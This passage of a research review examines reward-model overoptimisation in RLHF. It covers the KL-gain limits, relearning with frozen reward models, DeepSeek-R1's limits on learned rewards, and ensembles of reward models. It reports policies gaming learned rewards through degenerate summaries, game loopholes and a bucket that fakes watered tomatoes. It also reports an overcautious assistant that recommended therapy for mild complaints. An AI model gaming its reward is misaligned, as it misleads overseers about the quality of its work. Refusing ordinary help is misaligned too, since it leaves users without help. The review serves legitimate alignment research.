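The second term comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead. This limit would hold even if the judges gave exact scores.

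Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), a larger divergence no longer raises the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, if 2pM is already much larger than 1. With p = 0.01, for example, the threshold is 6.4 nats for 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000. The largest possible gain rises from 3.6σ to 4.2σ, or about 17%. Doubling the threshold from 6.4 to 12.8 nats would take about 18 million comparisons.

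These figures are upper limits. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets for which a policy achieves a gain of the same form, but there ten times the data adds only half as much, about 1.15 nats. The theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover new comparisons collected as the policy improves.

The simplified model explains why the gains level off but not why the true reward falls. In the proof, the ideal reward model scores every response at its expected true reward given the data. A response that nobody judged gets an average score, so optimisation has no reason to favour it, and more optimisation never does harm. Real reward models can give such responses very high scores. The simplified model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a judgement about one response provides no information about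 the quality of a similar one. Only p allows for any transfer between prompts.

The team tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then applied best-of-N sampling to 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any N.

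The peaks closely followed a curve of the form a + b√(ln M). The curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) when the labels were noise-free, and 95% to 96% when they were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. Results were similar when the team gave more weight to responses with high predictions instead of picking the single best one. This weighting approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach.

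The experiment rules out fast growth more convincingly than it establishes the exact curve. For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, the R² was 99.2% for √(ln M), 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The first two curves are hard to tell apart over this range, though statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the larger reward models. The fits concern the height of the peak, not its distance from the base policy, so the figure of 2.3 nats comes from the theory alone. The experiment used no human labels or reinforcement learning, and choosing from 8,192 responses reaches only about 8 nats from the base policy. Finding the best N also required the gold scores, which a developer relying on human judges would not have.

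### What happens with human judges

Overoptimisation also occurs when the labels come from people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. People compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and several other sources, so the data went well beyond the base policy's output. Even so, a policy trained too long against the reward model produced degenerate summaries while its predicted reward kept rising.

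Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar pattern on the same task with DPO and the two related methods. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the share of comparisons the models won rose and then fell. Under loose KL limits, models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. The problem therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, although GPT-4 is only a stand-in for human readers.

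Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without collecting new judgements. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy on the first reward model and scored the policy's responses with both. The two scores agreed closely early in training. Later the second reward model gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. Larger reward models were also more robust to overoptimisation in the later experiments with a gold model.

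The gap between the two scores probably understates the error. Both reward models were trained on the same crowdworkers' judgements of the same kinds of responses, so they may share errors that don't show up in the gap. Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive for this reason. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness.

Early versions of their chat assistant failed more visibly, recommending therapy or professional help in response to almost any sensitive message, even when the user had expressed only mild displeasure. The team concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness. To produce the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. By the end of training, the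 policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the range found in the data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside their range. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts that asked for help.

Bai and colleagues also measured how often a reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices as the responses improved. It was right for 74% of pairs from the base policy, 70% of pairs from a form of best-of-N sampling (usually with N = 16), and 67% of pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward model's advantage over guessing shrank by about 30%, from 24 percentage points to 17.

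Little of this drop can come from unfamiliar data, because the reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources. The team attributes the drop to good responses being harder to tell apart. Even within the earlier data, accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses had high scores. They give three reasons: subtle differences take more skill to judge, the data contain fewer excellent responses, and two excellent responses tend to have similar scores. To isolate the effect of distribution shift, researchers would need a second reward model trained on the same number of comparisons from the base policy alone. If it scored well below 67% on the trained policies' responses, the difference would show how much accuracy was lost because the responses were unfamiliar.

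Crowdworkers also compared versions of the assistant from different stages of training. The assistant improved considerably, but the ratings did not match the reward model's predictions, even though the model's probabilities had been well calibrated on held-out helpfulness data. The team attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

### Limiting the use of learned rewards

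One practical response is to use a reward model only where nothing better is available. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained a language model to solve problems step by step. A program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems and ran its code on test cases. The team did not use neural reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

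The team trained an earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps using only rules of this kind. Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference policy for the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. Letting a model move away from its starting point is much safer with a rule than with a learned reward, because a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is just as accurate after an unusual line of reasoning as after a familiar one. Tests of code, however, can miss mistakes.

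No such program exists for judging the quality of an essay. For general requests, Guo and colleagues used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because the policy could learn to exploit preference rewards if it trained on them for longer. They describe large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

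The published evidence for the 400-step limit is thin. DeepSeek-AI's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a graph in which predicted helpfulness rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons of answers to questions that did not require reasoning, so it was not meant to measure contest programming. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or it may have become more helpful in other ways but worse at programming.

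Over the final stage as a whole, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The rule-based rewards were active throughout this stage, so these gains cannot be attributed to the preference rewards alone. A language model judges the AlpacaEval answers, and another language model chose the preferred answers in the helpfulness data, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect preferences that the two models share.

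## What happens when a new agent is trained from scratch on a learned reward?

A reward model used to train an agent from scratch has to guide it from random behaviour to competence. To check whether it can, researchers freeze the reward model, train a new agent with random initial weights on it, and measure the new agent's true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the new agent the relearner and the first agent, whose behaviour supplied the comparisons, the sampler.

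A sampler can do well even if another agent could not learn the task from its reward model. The sampler trains on a series of versions of the model, each updated with comparisons of its recent behaviour. In the earlier example of a corridor with 20 rooms, a version that is accurate only for the next few rooms is enough to move the agent forward. By the end of training, the sampler has settled into particular habits and may never enter the states where the final version is wrong. A relearner has only the final version, starts from random behaviour, and can end up in states the sampler never visited.

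McKinney and colleagues concede that a relearning failure may not matter to someone who only wants an agent that works passably in the training environment, since that person can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. But they argue that the method has then learned a policy and not a reward function. A learned reward function should also work for a stronger training algorithm or a different kind of network. A relearner's failure also suggests that the sampler might find the same errors if its training continued without new comparisons.

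### Comparisons from the start of training only

In an early experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for their reward model at the beginning of training, so the model got no new data afterwards. They otherwise left their method unchanged. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, with 700 labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game.

The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events forever. The team's explanation is that the agent's occupancy measure changes as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. Pong fits this explanation well because a randomly moving agent loses almost every point, so the early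 clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones.

Mistaken judgments cannot explain this result, because the program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Using several networks did not prevent it either, since the predicted reward in these experiments was by default the average of three. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The experiment is not quite a relearning test, because no earlier agent had succeeded with the same reward model.

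### Reward models frozen after full training

The reward models in that experiment were trained only on beginners' play. A reward model trained on an agent's play from the start through to success might do better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their reward models learned from 6,800 comparisons, 500 from the start and the rest spread over the agent's training. For each game, the team took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

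New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained together with their reward models, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the agents found loopholes in the learned reward, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted. The new agents should have had an advantage, because they got good rewards from the first step and their reward models came from the best runs.

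Ibarz and colleagues also compared predicted and true rewards along the play of successfully trained agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on a program's labels matched the game score well on its own agent's play, but the learned reward still misled a new agent in that game. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, a low test error also failed to reveal this kind of problem, but here even a test on a skilled agent's current play did not reveal it.

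The team had added the three games because they are hard to explore, and agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In the main experiments, agents therefore began by imitating an expert player. An agent that follows an expert's route sees a small part of a large game, so comparisons of its behaviour may cover little of what another agent can reach. This is a plausible reason for the failures, but the experiment did not test it. The team describes the new agents as trained "from scratch", but they may also have started by imitating the expert, in which case their behaviour was not random at first.

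Agents trained together with their reward models sometimes found loopholes too. Their scores dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. They suggest that new labels close a loophole once the behaviour that exploits it becomes common enough to appear in the comparisons. If so, the errors are also present in ordinary training, but continued labelling prevents lasting harm.

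### A better sampler can leave a worse reward model

Ibarz and colleagues gave this experiment half a page, but McKinney and colleagues made relearning their main subject and looked for conditions that make it fail. Their first experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends on its forward speed and the effort it uses. A program generated the labels by sampling from the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward, so the labels contained random mistakes but no systematic ones.

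The team trained every reward model on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds, and varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds. This ranged from 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to 160,000 (8 million in total). For each setting, they ran the whole process 10 times and trained five relearners on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 relearners.

The samplers did better with more training, but the relearners did worse. A developer who judged the reward models by the samplers' performance would have preferred the ones that were worst for training new agents.

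McKinney and colleagues think that the comparisons were too concentrated in high-reward behaviour. In a dataset from an 8-million-step run, most clips showed the robot running well, while a dataset from a 1-million-step run was spread more evenly over good and bad behaviour. With few comparisons from the transition between bad and good behaviour, a reward model may overfit to the high-reward region and give poor guidance to an agent that cannot run yet.

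Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a sampler needs 400,000 steps to learn to run well, and its training includes 50 evenly spaced rounds, each adding 40 comparisons of its latest behaviour. In a training run of 1 million steps, 20 rounds fall within the learning period and supply 800 comparisons. In a training run of 8 million steps, only two or three rounds do, and they supply about 100. The remaining comparisons, roughly 1,900, show a competent runner. This doesn't harm the sampler, because it has already learned to run by the time the later comparisons arrive.

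A new agent trained from scratch starts as a beginner, but the reward model's data mostly cover a skilled agent. Christiano and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, where the data covered beginners and the agent then became more skilled. The new agent has to pass through every stage from random to expert behaviour, so it needs a reward model that is reasonably accurate at all of them.

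The crowding hypothesis is based on a comparison of example datasets, and longer training may have changed other things about the data. One could test the hypothesis by keeping the 8-million-step samplers but choosing the clips so that low, medium and high rewards appear equally often. If the hypothesis is right, the relearners should improve.

Knowing the relearners' predicted rewards would also help. If a relearner earns less true reward than the sampler but more predicted reward, it is exploiting an error in the learned reward, as the policy did in Tien and colleagues' feeding task. If it earns less of both, the learned reward may be correct about which behaviour is best but too uninformative for an untrained agent to learn that behaviour. The crowding hypothesis suggests the second kind of failure, whereas the Atari agents clearly showed the first.

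### Spurious rewards in an unvisited room

The other main experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows more directly how an error outside the data can attract a relearner. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, divided in half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent gets a reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers learned to do this and then spent most of their time there, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little about the outside half.

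In this experiment, the team calculated a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, so the relearner did not have to explore and would usually find the highest predicted reward even if it was in the wrong place. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. In the failures, the network had given some cell outside a higher reward than any cell inside.

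The network's input format probably made such errors likely. Each input was a list with a 1 for the current cell and a 0 for every other cell, so the inputs for neighbouring cells had nothing in common. If a cell appears in no comparison, training never adjusts the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. The predicted reward there depends heavily on random initial values, much like the predictions for the 1,000 unjudged behaviours in the earlier example.

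The team then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. Each network trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the reward was the average of their normalised outputs. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The five networks made different errors in the outside half, so averaging partly cancelled them and lowered the highest spurious rewards. Averaging changed little in the inside half, where the networks had data. The samplers performed almost the same with one network as with five, so the benefit appeared only in relearning.

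The number of networks needed depends on the size of the errors. Averaging five independent errors divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. In the example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours, this lowers the typical highest prediction from 3.2 to about 1.4, which is still above the best judged behaviour's 1.1. Getting below 1.1 would take nine networks, or more if their errors were correlated. The two-room grid especially suits an ensemble because its errors come from random initial weights and so are nearly independent.

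McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize. The true rewards were simple, and in HalfCheetah the reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs. They do not know whether the Atari failures have the same cause, and they warn that training the sampler less or using an ensemble might not help in larger problems. The HalfCheetah reward model was a single network, so those experiments provide no evidence about ensembles.

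In a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells, where the agent had to walk to one corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and longer sampler training did not significantly harm them. After 400,000 steps, however, the learned reward began to move away from the true one as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that cannot change the best policy. The team suggests that in such a simple world a sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, which makes the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah unlikely.

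Relearning can also succeed with a learned reward. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2020 method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. New agents trained from scratch on that reward matched the expert. Whether relearning fails therefore depends on the method and the data.

### A frozen reward model that often worked

A more recent experiment comes close to relearning and has a more encouraging result. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) study environments whose own reward signal contains a planted loophole. In one, an agent should push a box upwards but can earn extra reward by repeatedly pressing a certain tile. Their method predicts how each suspicious piece of new experience would change the agent's policy and discards the experience if the change looks bad. As a much simpler comparison,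 they trained a reward model on harmless early data, froze it, and let the agent continue learning from that model's rewards.

This simple approach did as well as training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including modified versions of HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. In the robot tasks, the harmless data came from a policy that acted at random. These results seem at first to contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that reward models trained only on early behaviour do poorly.

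Several differences could explain this. The reward model of Opryshko and colleagues learned from a numerical reward at every step, which is far more informative than a choice between two clips. The robots' rewards depend mostly on speed and effort, and a network that learns this relationship at low speeds may extrapolate it well to high speeds. Data from random behaviour also covers the stage at which an untrained agent needs guidance, so the good results in HalfCheetah do not conflict with the crowding hypothesis. Finally, the agents kept the weights and stored experience from an initial phase of training, so they were not strictly relearning from scratch.

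Freezing the reward model also helped in this setup because the early data contained almost none of the planted rewards, which the model would have learned to predict if it had kept training. If the labels came from human judges who recognised the exploit as bad, continued training would have the advantage, because new labels would correct the reward model.

In the other two tasks, the frozen reward model failed. Absent Supervisor is a grid in which the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. A supervisor was always present in the early data but absent half the time later. The agent should avoid the cell in both cases. With the frozen reward model, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. The learned reward was inaccurate in the new situation. The agent had not simply exploited the planted loophole, because the reward it received from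 the environment was low too. In another variant, Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors shown from one to ten, a purely visual change, and the networks' predicted rewards again deviated significantly from the true ones.

The second failure is different because a reward model could evaluate its input correctly and still be wrong about the world. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so the agent appears to do well while the real tomatoes dry out. This is similar to the robot hand that appeared to grasp an object on camera.

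Averages also hid some failures among the five successes. In one of the ten Ant runs, the agent's predicted reward rose far above anything it could actually earn, while its true performance collapsed. Because this happened only once, it barely affected the mean. A developer who trains a single agent on a frozen reward model would not have nine other runs for comparison.

### Why frozen reward models work for language models

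Three years after Christiano and colleagues warned against static feedback, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported success with training each policy on a fixed reward model. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

One possible explanation is that only the 2020 system had a KL penalty. The 2017 system trained its simulated robots with an algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update, but many small updates can add up to a large distance. Another is that larger models generalise better and the 2020 team had better labels.

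A 2019 experiment helps to separate these explanations. Ziegler and colleagues already used a KL penalty when they fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter model. They trained some reward models only on the original model's outputs and others on comparisons they kept collecting during training. The two approaches did equally well at continuing a text in a given style, with labellers split 50–50 for positive sentiment and 48–52 for vivid description. But for summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with continued data collection 71% of the time, and the other policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

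The KL penalty was therefore not enough to make static data as good as fresh data, at least for a harder task and a model of that size. It may still have prevented a worse result, since the policy that lost 71% of comparisons was inferior but didn't collapse like the Atari agents. Both systems summarised Reddit posts and had the penalty, so the 2020 system's success must depend on something other than the penalty.

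The number of labels is an unlikely explanation, since the 2019 team used 60,000 choices among four summaries and the 2020 dataset contains about 65,000 choices between two. Label quality improved, however. In 2019, the researchers agreed with their labellers on 46% of the four-way choices between summaries, where guessing would give 25%. In 2020, they agreed on 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, agreement rose from 28% to 54%. The researchers' agreement with each other on this scale was 47% in 2019 (a figure that also covered the sentiment task) and 46% in 2020. The judgements were apparently about as difficult as before, and the labellers came much closer to the researchers' standards.

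Better labels can explain why the 2020 summaries were better, but they less convincingly explain why fixed reward models worked. In 2019, the policies with static data and those with fresh data used labels from the same service, so poor labels alone would not produce the gap between them. Poor labels cannot explain the 2017 failure either, because a program supplied correct labels.

Larger models are a more plausible explanation, because the 2020 team used reward models and policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. This fits Gao and colleagues' later finding that larger reward models lose accuracy more slowly. But the 2020 policies also started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, so they had less to improve than the 2019 policies, which started from a general language model.

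The 2020 data were also less static than the comparison with 2017 implies. The team alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons, which included summaries from the current policy, and retraining its models on everything collected so far. Each reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained on it, but its training data often included summaries from earlier policies trained in the same way. The reward models in 2017 and in Ziegler and colleagues' static runs had no such data. The 2020 result shows that developers can update a reward model in occasional large batches, but it is much weaker evidence that comparisons of the initial policy's outputs alone would have been enough.

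To tell the remaining explanations apart, researchers would need to repeat the 2020 experiment using only comparisons between summaries from the initial policy, with the same labellers and number of labels. If the large models did as well as before, the likely reason for their success would be their ability to generalise, but if the gap from 2019 returned, it would be the data from trained policies. Researchers could then vary the size of the models and the strength of the KL penalty one at a time.

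A KL penalty could help a game-playing agent only if the agent already had a good starting point, perhaps from imitating a person. In the main experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, part of the agents' training objective resembled such a penalty, because it favoured the expert's actions in the situations the expert had recorded. If the new agents were trained with it too, it did not prevent them from failing in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. But it applied only in the recorded situations, so a penalty on the agent's behaviour in every situation might work better.

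## Do ensembles of reward models catch the errors?

Averaging five reward models kept new agents out of the wrong half of the two-room grid. An ensemble can help because averaging cancels errors that differ between its members, and because disagreement among them can be a sign that a score is unreliable. Both benefits require members that make different mistakes. Reward models for language usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same comparisons, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

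### Making the members differ

The way to build an ensemble that takes the least compute is to fine-tune each member with a different random seed. For each member, a developer copies a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with a new one that outputs a score, and trains the whole network on the comparisons. The seed sets the new layer's initial weights and the order of the data. Resampling the data for each member makes the members differ somewhat more. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the data.

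Ensemble members can share most of their weights to save computation. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes putting several output layers on one shared network as a common strategy. Another option is to keep a pretrained network fixed and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each member.

These ensemble members all start from the same pretrained network, so they share what it learned about text. Repeating the pretraining with a new seed for each member takes far more compute, but it gives each one different initial weights and a different sample of text to learn from.

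### Combining their scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance,

where the variance is taken over the members' scores for the same response and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five members give a response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8. The mean is 1.8, the minimum is 0.9, and the mean minus half the variance is about 0.7. If all five members give another response 1.5, it scores 1.5 under every rule. The mean therefore prefers the first response because of one member's outlying score, and the other two rules prefer the second.

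Training on comparisons leaves each member's zero point arbitrary for every prompt, which complicates taking the minimum across members. Suppose one member scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the second member alone determines the ranking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because changing a member's zero point shifts the mean scores of both answers by the same amount.

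### What correlation costs

In the example with 1,000 unjudged behaviours, averaging five members with independent errors lowers the highest false prediction from 3.2 to about 1.4, and averaging 20 lowers it to about 0.7. Taking the minimum of five members lowers it to about 0.8, and subtracting half the variance from their mean lowers it to about 1.2.

Suppose instead that any two members' errors on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. Each error is then like the sum of two parts with equal variances, one shared by all members and one specific to that member. Averaging reduces only the second part. The highest false prediction is about 2.5 when five members are averaged, and about 2.3 even with infinitely many. Taking the minimum of five members' predictions brings it down to about 1.9. Even with unlimited members, averaging could bring the highest false prediction below the best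 judged behaviour's 1.1 only if the correlation were under about 0.12.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem in general. If J members have errors with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

If the errors of an ensemble's J members have pairwise correlation ρ, the ensemble is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, no ensemble is better than two independent members, however many models it contains.

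The formula itself is old, from the statistics of surveys, but Afrin and Shihab connect it to disagreement and to search. If the members have the same zero point, the expected variance between their scores is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J.

In the example with five members, the disagreement is 0.8 when their errors are independent and 0.4 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ensemble with correlated errors shows half as much disagreement, even though its mean is less reliable.

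Their guarantee for search concerns a program that draws K responses and picks the one with the highest mean score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the mean overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean. (A constant error for the whole prompt would add to this, but it doesn't affect which response wins.) The chosen response is worse than the best of the K by at most twice as much. In the example with infinitely many members and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.5 and the bound is 2.6, close to the 2.3 above.

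The guarantee depends on knowing v for the responses the search produces. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has seen. They note that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble. Distribution shift is one way it fails, because the errors grow as the policy moves away from the data.

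### Large gains with simulated judges

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. In one version of the data, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in their fine-tuning seeds.

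In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses (about 8.4 nats), all three rules raised the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case. The mean overoptimised with flipped labels but still ended well above the single models.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it was for a typical prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models and flipped labels, the three rules beat single models on only about 58% of prompts. Some of the gain also came from stopping the comparison at 12,500 responses, when single models had already passed their peak. Stopping earlier would probably have narrowed the gap.

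The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without any notable loss of performance, and this result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this stronger penalty lowered performance significantly.

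The rule for combining the ensemble's scores also mattered more here. With 7-million-parameter reward models and flipped labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single models 51% of the time, compared with 58% for the minimum and 59% for the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean won 56% of the time and the variance penalty 63%. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

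Coste and colleagues' measurements of disagreement between ensemble members partly explain this. When reinforcement learning maximised the members' mean reward, the variance between them rose almost threefold with correct labels and about 2.5-fold with flipped ones. With the variance penalty and flipped labels, it rose by only about 20%. Members that share a pretrained network can therefore disagree about new responses, and a policy that maximises their mean reward moves towards responses on which they disagree.

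The setup probably favours ensembles, however. Flipping labels at random made the members disagree much more from the start, even though all five trained on the same flipped labels, so each seems to have fitted the noise differently. Averaging works well on errors that differ between members. But when human judges share a bias, every member can learn it from the data, and then no rule for combining the members' scores would remove it.

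Coste and colleagues also optimised against each of the five ensemble members separately. Optimising against the member with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, but optimising against others with lower losses did, so lower test error did not reliably mean less overoptimisation.

### Human preferences and shared faults

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements instead and tested how much the pretraining seed matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering requests as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles, where the reward models scored only whether a summary agreed with its source.

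The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% if they did not.

The team also used one model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the others. The first model scored it 2.2 points higher than a random summary. Models from the same pretrained network showed about 89% of this gain on average, and models with a different pretraining seed about 76%. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Bai and colleagues' check had similar pretraining, which is another reason to think the check understated the problem.

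Ensembles of five reward models chose better outputs than a single model, and those with different pretraining seeds did best. In best-of-64 sampling with the largest reward models, the chosen Reddit summaries beat those of the initial policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. These ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and a larger T5 reward model acted as the judge. For the assistant, with the best of 32 responses chosen, the corresponding win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

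The differences were larger when reinforcement learning went too far. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the team lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The judge's average score then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the ensemble of pretraining seeds. Different pretraining prevented most of the collapse, but more optimisation still made the responses worse.

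The judge's ratings were probably too high, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences, found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

Combining the scores more cautiously did not help much. The mean usually did as well as the alternatives or better. The minimum was generally worse, though it had a slight advantage on Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models. These results differ from Coste and colleagues', perhaps because flipped labels make it more common for a single member's score to be far too high.

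Some faults appeared in every member, so no ensemble could prevent them. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the responses were lists when the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward models scored factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chances for error. Ensembles gave little benefit on this task, presumably because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy.

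Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Bastani and colleagues' straight line is an extreme case, since the members of an ensemble of such lines would barely disagree.

### Does disagreement show where the errors are?

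Gleave and Irving tested how well disagreement between an ensemble's members predicts its error. They built ensembles to judge summaries, starting from pretrained models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons, then trained the ensembles on a subset of the data with labels drawn from the oracle's predictions. This let them measure each ensemble's error exactly, as the gap between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's.

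Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference. In a separate test, they used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, and the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspect that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike.

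None of the summaries in this test came from a policy trained against the ensemble. Disagreement among the members might be more informative on such a policy's outputs, where Coste and colleagues saw it rise sharply, but it could still reveal only the errors that the members do not share.

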